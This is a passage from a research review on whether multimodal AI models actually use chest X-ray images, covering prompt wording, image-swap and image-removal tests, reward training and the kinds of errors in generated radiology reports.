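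Mayer and colleagues then gave eight of the models two other prompts. The first assigned the role of a medical expert and asked for an answer "solely based on the attached medical image, ignoring population biases". It did not improve accuracy on either kind of image. The second assigned the same role but warned that the image "might contain rare cases or non-standard anatomy". It raised accuracy on atypical images by 4 to 14 points in seven models and lowered it by 6 points in GLM-4.5V.

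Both prompts contain the role, so the difference between them must come from the rest of the wording. The expert prompt also contains the instruction about biases, so it does not test the role alone. It seems unlikely that a helpful role and a harmful instruction canceled each other out, because an instruction of this kind ought to help.

A more specific hint had a much larger effect. Mayer and colleagues told three models that the image probably showed atypical anatomy, named the answer that implied, and asked them to answer differently only if the image gave direct evidence. The hint was correct for atypical images, and GPT-5's accuracy on them rose from 44% to 95%. It was wrong for typical images, and accuracy on those fell from 80% to 42%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy changed by similar amounts and Llama 4 Maverick's by much less. This method isn't usable because the person writing the prompt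 has to know the answer. The results do suggest that an expert role achieves so little because "You are a medical expert" contains no information about the patient, while these models respond strongly to text that does, even when it is false.

The benchmark also includes a small set of clinical decisions based on 70 of the images. In one, the model sees a pregnancy ultrasound and has to say whether one resuscitation team is enough for the delivery, which depends on whether there is more than one baby. GPT-5 was right for 88.6% of the atypical images and 22.9% of the typical ones, the reverse of the pattern in the main test. Its overall accuracy was about 56%, not much better than chance. All three models tended to choose the cautious option, which was correct for the atypical images and wrong for the typical ones. The prompt for these questions had no expert role, so a clinical question alone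 can make a model more cautious, as the medical roles did in triage.

### Examples, reasoning steps and the wording of the question

Other changes to a prompt can have much larger effects than a role. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can locate a named abnormality on a chest X-ray. They laid an eight-by-eight grid over each X-ray and asked for the square where the abnormality was most prominent. An answer counted as a hit if the abnormality covered at least half of that square, with a more lenient rule for the few abnormalities too small to do so.

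One study compared a basic prompt, a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt with three solved examples of the same abnormality. All three prompts assigned the role of an expert chest radiologist, so the role can't explain the differences in their results.

| Model | Basic prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Three solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 17.7% | 22.5% | 32.0% |
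| GPT-4 | 39.1% | 37.8% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5 | 49.7% | 47.4% | 52.1% |

Choosing squares at random would give a hit rate of 11.9%, and radiologists reached 80.1%. MedGemma, prompted as an expert chest radiologist, therefore scored closer to chance than to the radiologists. When Gosai and colleagues removed the randomness from its output, it named one of the same two squares near the center of the image in 96.7% of cases. For pleural effusion, the condition in the invented case, its hit rate with the basic prompt was 10.0%, compared with 8.6% for random choice.

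Three solved examples nearly doubled MedGemma's average score, but it may not have become better at recognizing disease, because the examples also show how to read the grid and where the abnormality in question usually appears. The two larger models gained only 2 or 3 points from the examples, perhaps because they had already learned both. Step-by-step reasoning raised MedGemma's score and slightly lowered those of the other two.

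The layout of the reasoning made a larger difference in *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (Berger, Bergau and colleagues, 2025). The team tried nine prompts on MedGemma 4B, which had to say which of 14 standard labels, such as "cardiomegaly" or "no finding", applied to each of 500 X-rays. They mainly measured performance by an F1 score, from 0 to 1, pooled over all labels. A free-form expert narrative scored 0.524, and a prompt that made the model check its own answer scored 0.514. Both did better than a twelve-step checklist (0.498) that the team had developed with radiologists and expected to do best. The narrative's advantage came mostly from finding more of the conditions that were there.

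The worst prompts scored about half as high as the best. One, which asked for a table of labels with confidence levels, scored 0.260, and a program could not read 48.2% of the resulting answers. This is a formatting failure, but a hospital's software could not use those answers either. Berger and colleagues describe the prompts without printing them, so readers cannot tell whether the word "expert" contributed to the best prompt's score.

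The order of two answer options can change a model's accuracy. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma 4B to classify 100 chest X-rays, half of them with pneumonia, as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". It was right 56% of the time when "pneumonia" came first and 75% when it came second. Calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores, its sensitivity was 12% (6 of 50 cases) with "pneumonia" first and 50% (25 of 50) with "pneumonia" second, with no false positives in either order.

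Other models in the same test were no more reliable. Gemma gave no usable answer for 84 of the 100 images when asked whether pneumonia was present, but answered nearly all of them when asked to choose between two options. LLaVA-Med scored exactly 50% with all six wordings because it gave the same answer for every image.

McLaughlin and colleagues also tested whether a model can detect more in an image than its short answers show. They asked the model for a detailed description that a physician would use, then had GPT-5.1 make the diagnosis from that description alone. This improved some of the scores, but not on the hardest kinds of images.

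### Information about the patient

What helps most reliably is more information. Han, Jeong and Shin (2025), in *Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in radiological quiz cases*, used 67 quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine and gave the images to three general-purpose models with six kinds of prompt. The best prompts, which an AI system had written, were 5.5 points more accurate than a basic prompt without standing instructions. Their lead over step-by-step and multi-agent prompts was smaller, and it could have been chance. Adding descriptive text to the images raised accuracy much more:

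- Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 46.3% to 66.2%.
- GPT-4o went from 43.5% to 57.5%.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 39.8% to 60.4%.

Some of this gain may come from the text rather than from better image reading. If a radiologist has described what the image shows, the model can diagnose from that description, which is easier than diagnosing from the image.

*Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (2023) argues that a model can't be expected to reproduce a radiologist's chest X-ray report from the image alone, because the reason for the examination partly determines what the radiologist writes about. Adding that reason to the input, and removing content from the reports that the input could not support, gave substantially better results than earlier systems. The systems are old, but the argument still holds. A radiologist who knows that the patient has a fever will comment on pneumonia even when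 there is none. A model given the same note can do likewise, and its report will then be closer to the reference report even if it is no better at detecting pneumonia.

The misleading hints in AdversarialAnatomyBench suggest that patient information also carries a risk that a role does not. Given a note with "known right effusion", the model may report a right effusion even after the fluid has gone.

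Several other radiology studies of prompts provide little evidence about images or the role. *Optimizing Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT*, on thoracic cases, is part of a line of research in which models mostly received written histories and findings. In *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM's diagnostic capabilities*, the model sorted the information in a written case, including the imaging findings, into categories before making a diagnosis. The new prompt called the model an experienced diagnostic radiologist, but the baseline prompt already called it a physician, so the study compared two medical roles with different instructions.

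### An experiment that would settle the question

No published study seems to have changed only the radiologist role in the prompt and had radiologists rate the chest X-ray reports without knowing which prompt produced them. *Evaluation of GPT-4 for chest X-ray impression generation* (2023) used human readers, but all its prompts began "Imagine you are a radiologist".

To test the radiologist role, researchers would keep the model, the images and the text of the request fixed and vary only the opening sentence that assigns the role. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* used the same kind of design on dental X-rays to test a different factor. It changed only the patient's stated race and sex, and kept the experienced-surgeon role, the image and the clinical details the same.

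Researchers should test several versions of the role sentence. One prompt would leave it out. Two or three would word the radiologist role differently, such as "You are an experienced radiologist" and "You are an expert chest radiologist". Another would assign an irrelevant role, such as an experienced gardener, since even a name or a favorite color could change a score in the text-only tests. The researchers should also reword the request itself to measure how much the results vary when the meaning stays the same. A role effect smaller than this variation, as in FOCUS, has no practical value. They should run each combination several times, because a model can write different reports for the same input.

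Tests of the expert role should use unpublished images, because a model may have been trained on public cases. In the study by Han and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.0% of the cases from before its knowledge cutoff and 23.5% of those from after it. Several radiologists should read each image to decide what it shows, because the original report leaves out some findings.

The test also has to be large enough. Suppose that $b$ is the share of abnormal images on which only the report with the role mentions the abnormality, and $c$ the share on which only the report without it does. The gain in sensitivity is then $b - c$. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need about

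$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\left[(b + c) - (b - c)^2\right]}{(b - c)^2}$$

abnormal images. If the role finds an extra 10% and loses 5%, the gain is 5 points and $n$ is about 460. The pneumonia test above had 50. Reports affirmed pneumothorax for 9% of the Stanford images, so an unselected sample would need more than 5,000 X-rays to contain enough of them. It is easier to pick abnormal and normal images deliberately and to report sensitivity and specificity instead of overall accuracy.

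Running six prompts five times each on 460 abnormal and 460 normal images would produce 27,600 reports. Software would have to extract the findings from most of them, and radiologists would rate a random sample. Before the radiologists see the sample, someone must delete phrases that reveal the prompt, such as "as an experienced radiologist". The researchers must also decide in advance how to score findings that a generated report doesn't mention. If the reference report reads "No pneumothorax" and the generated report doesn't mention pneumothorax, the specificity depends on whether the omission counts as a correct negative.

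If the role raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, it has probably just made the model more likely to report disease, and a plain instruction to be cautious might do the same. If sensitivity rises while specificity holds, the role has helped the model use the image. If the radiologists prefer the reports written in the role but sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the role has improved the writing but not the reading of the images.

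## Whether the generated text depends on the X-ray

A model can write a fluent and even correct report without using the X-ray. In *GPT-4V Cannot Generate Radiology Reports Yet*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 with vision did this, and they later extended the work to GPT-4o. Both models are long out of date, but the idea behind the test is still useful. If a model uses the X-ray, its report should change when the patient's condition does.

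Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 800 examinations from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert Plus and IU X-ray. Their basic prompt gave the model the role of a professional chest radiologist and asked for the findings and impression. Other versions added the reason for the examination, instructions on 14 conditions, a step in which the model labeled the conditions before writing, or a few example reports. On MIMIC-CXR, GPT-4o's F1 score for conditions it reported as present was 0.134 with the basic prompt and 0.273 with the reason for the examination added, the highest of the five versions. The best specialist system of the time reached 0.473.

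They then sorted 300 MIMIC-CXR examinations into 13 groups by the conditions in the radiologist's report. A model that uses the image should report pleural effusion more often in the effusion group than in the pneumothorax group. To check this, they used the chi-square statistic, which compares each observed count $O$ with the count $E$ expected if every group had the same mix of labels:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O - E)^2}{E}$$

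The radiologists' labels gave a test statistic of 1,770, which rules out a common mix across the groups. GPT-4o's labels gave 66, which is no evidence of a difference between the groups. But 66 is suspiciously low, because the statistic should average about 144 for a table of this size even if the groups were alike. One examination can belong to several groups, which makes the groups look more similar than they are. A separate check of individual conditions found some dependence on the true condition in 5 of 12 comparisons. GPT-4o probably used a little information from the images, but far too little to be useful.

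Two radiologists also rated impressions for 50 cases without knowing who had written them. They considered all 50 of the hospital's impressions usable, compared with 46 of those from a fine-tuned Llama 2 and 36 of those from GPT-4 with vision. Both models worked from the correct list of conditions instead of the image, so this small study tested only their writing.

### How a model can be right without the image

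A model can sometimes answer a question about an X-ray correctly from the wording of the question alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model that cannot process images on 100,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On questions held back from training, it did better than every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It can only have learned patterns in how the test's writers phrased questions and answers.

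A model can also write correct text without using the X-ray because normal findings are common. Of the Stanford reports that clearly stated whether pneumothorax was present, about three in four ruled it out, so a model that always wrote "No pneumothorax" would agree with those reports. Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to interpret a chest X-ray without attaching one. It returned a findings section describing a normal heart, clear lungs, no effusion and no pneumothorax, and an impression of no acute abnormality. That report would be right for a healthy patient. For the patient in the invented case, it would correctly rule out pneumothorax but miss the effusion and the enlarged heart.

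The prompt may also contain text that answers the question, such as an earlier report, and the model can repeat it.

Training does little to prevent any of this when the text alone predicts most of the answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) puts this in terms of the training loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer, and let $H$ be the average uncertainty that remains about the answer. The best possible model without the image then has a higher loss than the best possible model with it by

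$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

which is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If this difference is small, a model can ignore the image and still come close to the lowest possible loss. Adding more training data of the same kind doesn't help. Since few words in a report depend heavily on the image, the incentive to use it may be weak even in training on real X-rays.

Access to the image raised the accuracy of commercial models by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across ten subject areas. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image, though a lucky guess is more likely with five attempts at each question.

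### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Researchers often test for false findings by asking the model about something that is not on the image and checking whether it says no. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) points out that if the image never changes, this method cannot show whether a correct "no" came from the image.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the question fixed and changed the image. It tested eight open-weight systems. Three are general-purpose models (Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3-VL 32B and Mistral Small 4 119B) and two are specialist models (MedGemma 1.5 4B and LLaVA-Med 7B). For comparison, MedGemma 27B and DeepSeek-R1 7B received only the question, and RAD-DINO, an image encoder with a simple classifier for each finding,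 received only the image.

The test had 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Most asked whether a named finding was "present in this chest X-ray". In 1,400 of these, the finding was present about half the time. In the other 452, it was always present, and a radiologist had marked its location with a box. The remaining 696 questions quoted a sentence from a report, usually with a planted error, and asked whether the sentence described the image accurately.

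Lotfinia and colleagues swapped in another patient's X-ray, covered part of the original with a black rectangle, or removed it, sometimes putting random noise or a photograph of a cat in its place. Their main measures come from the swaps. A same-label swap keeps the correct answer the same, and an opposite-label swap reverses it. If a model correctly answered "yes" when asked whether the patient in the invented case has a pleural effusion, it should still answer "yes" for another patient with an effusion and change to "no" for a patient without one.

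Let $C$ be the set of questions that the model answered correctly with the original X-ray, and $a_j$ its answer to question $j$. The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the percentage of these answers that stay the same after a same-label swap. The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the percentage that change after an opposite-label swap:

$$\text{UAR} = \frac{100}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} \mathbf{1}\{a_j^{\text{same}} = a_j\} \qquad \text{OFR} = \frac{100}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} \mathbf{1}\{a_j^{\text{opposite}} \neq a_j\}$$

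The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A model could reach a high OFR by changing its answer at random, so Lotfinia and colleagues subtract the changes that occur when the answer should have stayed the same. The result is the swap specificity premium (SSP):

$$\text{SSP} = \text{OFR} - (100 - \text{UAR})$$

Three invented models show how it behaves.

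| Invented model | UAR | OFR | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 100 | 0 | 0 − (100 − 100) = 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 − (100 − 50) = 0 |
| Always right | 100 | 100 | 100 − (100 − 100) = 100 |

The model that always answers "yes" is correct exactly when the finding is present. None of its correct answers changes after either swap, so its SSP is 0.

An unchanged answer is correct after a same-label swap, and a changed answer is correct after an opposite-label swap, so UAR and OFR are accuracies on the replacement images. Because every question has one replacement of each kind, SSP equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 100, or twice the balanced accuracy minus 100. A model that gives the same answer for every image has a balanced accuracy of 50%, and so an SSP of 0, no matter how many questions in the test have that answer.

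### Three kinds of system

Lotfinia and colleagues sorted the systems by a rule they had fixed before running the opposite-label swap. They counted a system as using the image if its SSP was reliably above zero, as ignoring the image if no correct answer changed after either swap, and as unstable if its answers changed without following the label.

| System | Accuracy on all questions | UAR | OFR | SSP | Category |
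|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 72.2%* | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | Uses the image |
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.8% | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | Uses the image |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 58.2% | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | Uses the image |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 65.0% | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | Uses the image |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 46.6% | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | Unstable |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 47.9% | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Ignores the image |
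| MedGemma 27B (text only) | 55.3% | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Ignores the image |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (text only) | 40.7% | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Ignores the image |

*RAD-DINO could not answer the 696 questions about sentences. SSP covers only questions that the system answered under both swaps, so it can differ slightly from the value calculated from the other columns.

LLaVA-Med received every X-ray but answered "yes" to every question. Mistral Small 4 changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the label was reversed and 13.6% when it stayed the same, so the changes barely depended on the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues ran a compressed version of Mistral Small 4 and a converted version of LLaVA-Med without checking either against the original, so these results may not hold for the original models.

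The four systems that use the image do so only in part. When the X-ray was replaced with one for which the opposite answer was correct, they kept 40% to 52% of their originally correct answers. Gemma 4's SSP of 30.9 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 65% on the replacement images. All four changed at least two thirds of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue that has filled with fluid or other material), but three of them changed fewer than 6% on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. All eight systems fell into the same categories on a second set of 1,380 questions from CheXpert, the Stanford data.

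Even an answer that changes with the label might not depend on the finding itself. The replacement X-rays match on only one label, and patients with a pneumothorax are more likely to have a chest tube, so a model could learn to answer "yes" when there is a tube. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) includes a stricter swap, in which the replacement resembles the original but has a different correct answer.

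Overall accuracy can be misleading, as MedGemma 27B's results show. Without any image, it scored 55.3%, higher than two models that had received the X-rays. It answered "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about findings, which gave it 91.8% on the questions where the finding was always present and "yes" was always correct. On the 1,400 questions whose correct answers were more evenly split between "yes" and "no", it scored 46.4%, less than the 53.6% it would have scored by always answering "no".

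The image helped on questions that can't be answered reliably without it. Compared with the text-only MedGemma 27B, balanced accuracy on these questions was 10.4 points higher for Gemma 4, 7.7 points higher for Qwen3-VL and 4.6 points higher for MedGemma 1.5 4B. These gains are modest for models whose developers present them as able to interpret images.

### What happens when the image is missing

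Removing the X-ray is simpler than swapping it, but the results are harder to interpret. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-ray with noise or the cat image, the three vision-language models that use the image either answered "no" to questions about findings or gave no answer. Gemma 4 mostly declined to answer for the cat, on the grounds that there was no chest. The accuracy that remains after removal therefore depends on a model's default answer and how often that answer is correct.

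*Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) reports removal tests for 21 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy fell from 76.2% with the real image to 54.4% with the question alone, and about 60% of the answers stayed the same. Two unrelated series of yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time if "yes" and "no" were equally common, as they nearly were here, so the 60% is not strong evidence against the models. It is more worrying that the models were more confident on average with a random image (0.901) than with the right one (0.871).

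Lotfinia and colleagues also found that confidence doesn't indicate whether a correct answer depended on the relevant part of the image. They covered the area that a radiologist had marked and compared the correct answers that changed with those that didn't. In every system that uses the image, average confidence was lower for the answers that changed. In Qwen3-VL, it was 82.3% for these answers and 93.5% for the others. This would be expected if the answers that changed were the ones the model was least sure of to begin with. Confidence was also high on wrong answers, averaging between 80.7% and 98.0% depending on the system.

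### Covering the finding, and the comparison with radiologists

Covering the boxed area changed 33.5% of MedGemma 1.5's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma 4's and 17.5% of Qwen3-VL's. Covering an equally large area elsewhere changed fewer, so these models use the right part of the image to some extent. The correct answers that didn't change weren't necessarily guesses, because a disease can leave signs outside the box. Two radiologists checked 120 of the boxes, and one judged only 58 accurate and the other only 47.

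The two radiologists in the study took the same test. One changed 38.4% of correct answers when the rectangle covered the marked area, and the other changed 13.3%. The rates for the models that use the image were between these two. A low rate of change is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use the image. Lotfinia and colleagues based their categories on the swaps alone.

Lotfinia and colleagues also repeated the covering test with "You are a radiologist reviewing a chest X-ray" at the start of the question. The share of correct answers that changed went from 29.8% to 28.2% in Gemma 4, from 33.5% to 36.9% in MedGemma 1.5 and from 17.5% to 22.4% in Qwen3-VL. LLaVA-Med still changed none. These shifts are small and go in both directions, so they don't show that the role makes a model rely more on the image. The researchers did not repeat the swaps with the role, so its effect on SSP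 is unknown.

Two radiologists read 200 X-rays, half of them with the finding in question. Their accuracy was 86.0% and 82.0%, compared with 50.0% to 73.0% for the eight systems. The systems that use the image found about as many of the abnormalities as the radiologists did, but they answered "yes" for 40% to 49% of the patients without the finding. The radiologists had the advantage of seeing the images at 512 by 512 pixels, while the models received them at 224 by 224. The two radiologists disagreed with each other on 19% of the cases. Both are co-authors of the study, although they did not know the models' answers while reading.

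The healthy patients matter because, without them, a model can score 100% by always answering "yes". LLaVA-Med did this on a second set of 80 X-rays. The finding was present in all of them, and three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%.

### When the model also has a report

Lotfinia and colleagues gave the models only a question and an image, but in a hospital a model may also receive a written report. In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) measured how a report changes the influence of the image on the model's answers. They tested MedGemma 27B, this time with images, on 3,199 chest X-rays from 293 patients. For each X-ray, the model answered 14 yes-or-no questions, first with the right image and then with one from another examination, usually of the same patient, while the question and the report stayed the same.

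Swapping the image changed 4.26% of the answers when the prompt included the report and 20.94% when it did not. The same effect appeared in two versions of Qwen3.5 and in LLaVA-NeXT, with differences of 13 to 20 percentage points.

A low rate of change can be reasonable, since following the report is sensible if it describes the image, and two X-rays of the same patient often call for the same answer. The finding being asked about had a different label on the new image in only about a fifth of the trials. But with the report present, the answers changed no more often in those trials (4.3%) than in the rest (4.8%), in a version of the test with a slightly different prompt.

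The image had some effect on the model's answer probabilities, but the report usually outweighed it. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues measured the difference between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no". With the report present, swapping the image moved this difference by more than 0.5 in 32.2% of trials, but changed the answer in fewer than 5%.

Warning the model that the report might be wrong did not clearly make its answers depend more on the X-ray. In a smaller test with one question per X-ray, swapping the image changed 1.50% of answers with the warning and 1.22% without it, a difference within the range of chance. An instruction to be careful may therefore not be enough to stop systems such as UniRG-CXR, which also receive the patient's previous report, from repeating an outdated finding.

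The image labels come from reports, so the study is better evidence of how much the answers change than of whether they are correct. Without the report, the model answered "yes" nearly every time to five of the 14 questions, including those on atelectasis and support devices, so it was hardly using the image for those questions either.

### Training that rewards better reports

Developers increasingly train report generators with reinforcement learning. The model writes several reports for the same image, software scores them against the radiologist's report, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This improves the scores, but higher scores don't show whether the model got better at recognizing disease or only at writing about what it could already detect.

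*Beyond Language Optimization* (2026) examines why GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, improved a Qwen3-VL model already trained on MIMIC-CXR reports in the usual way. Zuo, Lu and colleagues swapped the vision encoders of the versions from before and after GRPO. If GRPO had improved the encoder, putting the new one in the old model should have improved its reports, but the scores hardly changed in either direction. Freezing the encoder during GRPO also made almost no difference.

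They also examined 100 test cases with 178 instances of disease. Reward training corrected 44 instances and introduced errors in 20. For more than 70% of the corrected instances, maps of which parts of the image influenced the report looked much the same in the diseased area before and after training. These maps are only a rough guide to what a network uses, so exchanging the encoders gives stronger evidence.

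The experiment shows that reward training did little to improve the visual representation, the information the encoder extracts from the image. It does not show whether the language model came to rely more on that information or became better at predicting what radiologists usually write. Running the image swaps before and after training would help distinguish these explanations.

Training the image encoder helped more with some diseases. After both ordinary and reward training, MedGemma 4B had not reported consolidation in any of the 199 test cases where the radiologist had. Zuo and colleagues trained a copy of the encoder on questions about marked regions of difficult X-rays, then transferred what it had learned to the original model wherever this improved the answers. The model then reported 32% of the consolidations, and its scores on ten other findings barely changed. The researchers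 were testing their own method, but the rise from zero suggests that the earlier training had left a gap in the model's visual ability.

### Free reports and closed models

A model answering a yes-or-no question can do little except use the image or give a default answer. A report contains many statements, and a model may use the image for only some of them. Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest applying the same swaps to generated reports. For the invented case, that would mean generating one report from the original X-ray and another from an X-ray without an effusion, then checking whether the sentence about the effusion changes. Software would also need a rule for reports that don't mention the effusion.

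The existing evidence on free-text reports comes mostly from tests with blank images. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision–Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays*, generated reports for 2,347 MIMIC-CXR X-rays, then repeated the test with blank images. They used a score that estimates how many errors a radiologist would find, inverted so that higher is better. With blank images, the score of their own small specialist model, CheXLoc, fell by 0.434 from 1.226, while the other systems' scores fell by 0.019 to 0.235. Comparing these drops somewhat favors CheXLoc, because a system with a low initial score has less room to fall. By subtraction, CheXLoc scored about 0.79 with blank images, which is more than the 0.694 that the much larger MAIRA-2 scored with real ones.

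In Liu and colleagues' published example, CheXLoc, MedGemma, MAIRA-2 and two other systems reported no abnormal findings for the blank image. *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026) describes a similar check with an all-black image. RGRG, a 2023 system that locates regions of the chest and then describes the ones it selects, still selected ten regions, compared with an average of 12.8 for real X-rays.

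The Lotfinia audit left out closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, because its confidence analysis needed token probabilities and fixed settings. Asadi and colleagues tested four closed models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six sets of questions about images and videos. Without the images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy. For the radiology questions, the prompt called the model an expert radiologist and told it to rely on the visual evidence, even when no image was supplied.

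The percentage exaggerates the problem for yes-or-no questions such as these. A model that scores 70% with the image and 50% by guessing without it keeps 71% of its accuracy, even if it learned nothing from the text. Asadi and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They asked models 200 questions that referred to an image but never supplied one. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. Telling them to base their statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

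Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached, attached nothing, and asked what "my chest X ray" showed and what the diagnosis was. Over 200 attempts, Gemini reported a disease more often than it reported a normal result or refused to answer. The models pointed out the missing image more often in ordinary chat applications than when a program called them directly, but they lost that advantage when a line stated how many attachments there were. A patient whose upload fails could therefore receive a diagnosis based on no image.

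Newer closed models score much higher with images than without them, at least outside medicine. In *HumanVQA* (2026), GPT-6 Luna scored 88.4% on general images and 54.3% without them, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.5% and 55.2%. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested how prior expectation and the image each affect the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon in November 2026, also without using X-rays. GPT-5 had great difficulty with the unusual anatomy in AdversarialAnatomyBench, so good results on everyday pictures may not carry over to medical ones.

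No published study seems to have run the swap test with chest X-rays on the closed models of late 2026. The test requires only a model's answers and a set of labeled X-rays, not access to the model's weights. Lotfinia and colleagues estimate that their full set of swaps and coverings takes a few thousand extra queries per system.

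## The errors that generated reports contain

A generated report can depend on the X-ray and still describe it wrongly. Most counts of these errors build on a scheme from Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*. Six radiologists compared the hospital's report for each of 50 MIMIC-CXR examinations with four alternative reports. They counted six types of error and marked each error as clinically significant or insignificant. The alternatives were real reports on other patients, which software had picked for their similarity to the hospital's report, so the counts don't show how often any model makes errors.

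Each row below changes the invented case, in which the reference report reads "Small right pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. No pneumothorax."

| Error type | Generated report |
|---|---|
| False finding | "Small right pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. Small right pneumothorax." |
| Omission | "Mild cardiomegaly. No pneumothorax." |
| Wrong location | "Small left pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. No pneumothorax." |
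| Wrong severity | "Large right pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. No pneumothorax." |
| Comparison that should not be there | "Small right pleural effusion, unchanged. Mild cardiomegaly. No pneumothorax." |
| Missing comparison | The original wording, if the radiologist had written "Small right pleural effusion, new since yesterday" |

The scheme compares the generated report with the radiologist's, so if a model correctly describes an old rib fracture that the radiologist didn't mention, the fracture counts as a false finding. This is why it matters whether an error is marked as significant. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists graded errors that researchers had planted in reports. The researchers had meant every error to be significant, but the radiologists graded 71% of the false findings as insignificant.

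### False findings and omissions

*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 856 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Each model described the findings, answered a yes-or-no question about one finding, and listed possible diagnoses. Half of the 44,888 errors in their answers were false findings, and 30% were omissions. GPT-5.1 made about three false findings for every omission, and Gemini 3 Flash nearly six. When asked only to describe the findings, GPT-5.1 made at least one error in 86.9% of its answers, and Gemini 3 Flash in 95.7%.

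These rates are probably too high, because software compared the answers with labels from the hospital's reports, which leave out some visible findings, and because a list of possible diagnoses is supposed to include diseases the patient may not have. The pattern of errors is more informative. The models most often invented common findings, such as lung opacity (a whiter area in the lung), pleural effusion and an enlarged heart. They most often missed rare ones, with omission rates of 75.0% for fractures and 71.2% for pneumothorax, but these rates come from only 18 images with a confirmed fracture and 21 with a confirmed pneumothorax.

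Learned expectation can produce both kinds of error. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a finding is present depend on how common it is and on how strongly the image points to it:

$$\frac{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{no finding} \mid \text{image})} = \frac{P(\text{finding})}{P(\text{no finding})} \times \frac{P(\text{image} \mid \text{finding})}{P(\text{image} \mid \text{no finding})}$$

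Suppose that 30% of the patients in the training reports have an effusion and 2% have a pneumothorax. A new X-ray has a faint sign of each, and each sign is five times as likely in a patient with the condition as in one without it. The probability of an effusion is then 68%, and that of a pneumothorax is 9%. A model that writes the more probable statement will report the effusion and rule out the pneumothorax. Among patients with the same signs, about a third of the reported effusions will be false, and one patient in eleven will have a pneumothorax that the model ruled out.

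This model's probabilities are exactly right, so the errors come from turning them into unqualified statements. Few training reports record any given rare finding, so leaving it out is the safer guess. Making a model more cautious about false findings tends to increase omissions. When Wang and Li combined the answers of all six models by voting, false findings fell by up to 84.8%, but omissions rose.

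CT scans are a more reliable check on a generated report than another doctor's report. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied 478 emergency patients in Seoul who had an X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. Five specialist models wrote reports from the X-rays alone. Software then extracted the findings from these reports and from the hospital's own, and the researchers checked the findings against the CT scans.

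| Author of the report | Effusions found (of 202) | Effusion reported in patients without one | Nodules or masses found (of 112) | Pneumothoraces found (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital radiologists | 43.1% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 7 |
| AIRead | 68.3% | 8.0% | 36.6% | 7 |
| MedGemma | 71.8% | 25.0% | 26.8% | 2 |
| MedVersa | 48.0% | 2.9% | 3.6% | 4 |
| MAIRA-2 | 43.6% | 8.7% | 7.1% | 5 |
| Lingshu | 21.3% | 9.8% | 0.9% | 0 |

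The radiologists' low rates are not all due to carelessness, because CT shows fluid and nodules that are invisible on an X-ray, and their reports had a median length of only five words. MedGemma's reports had a median length of 275 words. MedGemma found the most effusions, but it also reported effusions in a quarter of the patients who had none. Two of the paper's authors hold shares in the company that makes AIRead, a commercial product, though a colleague without such ties handled the data.

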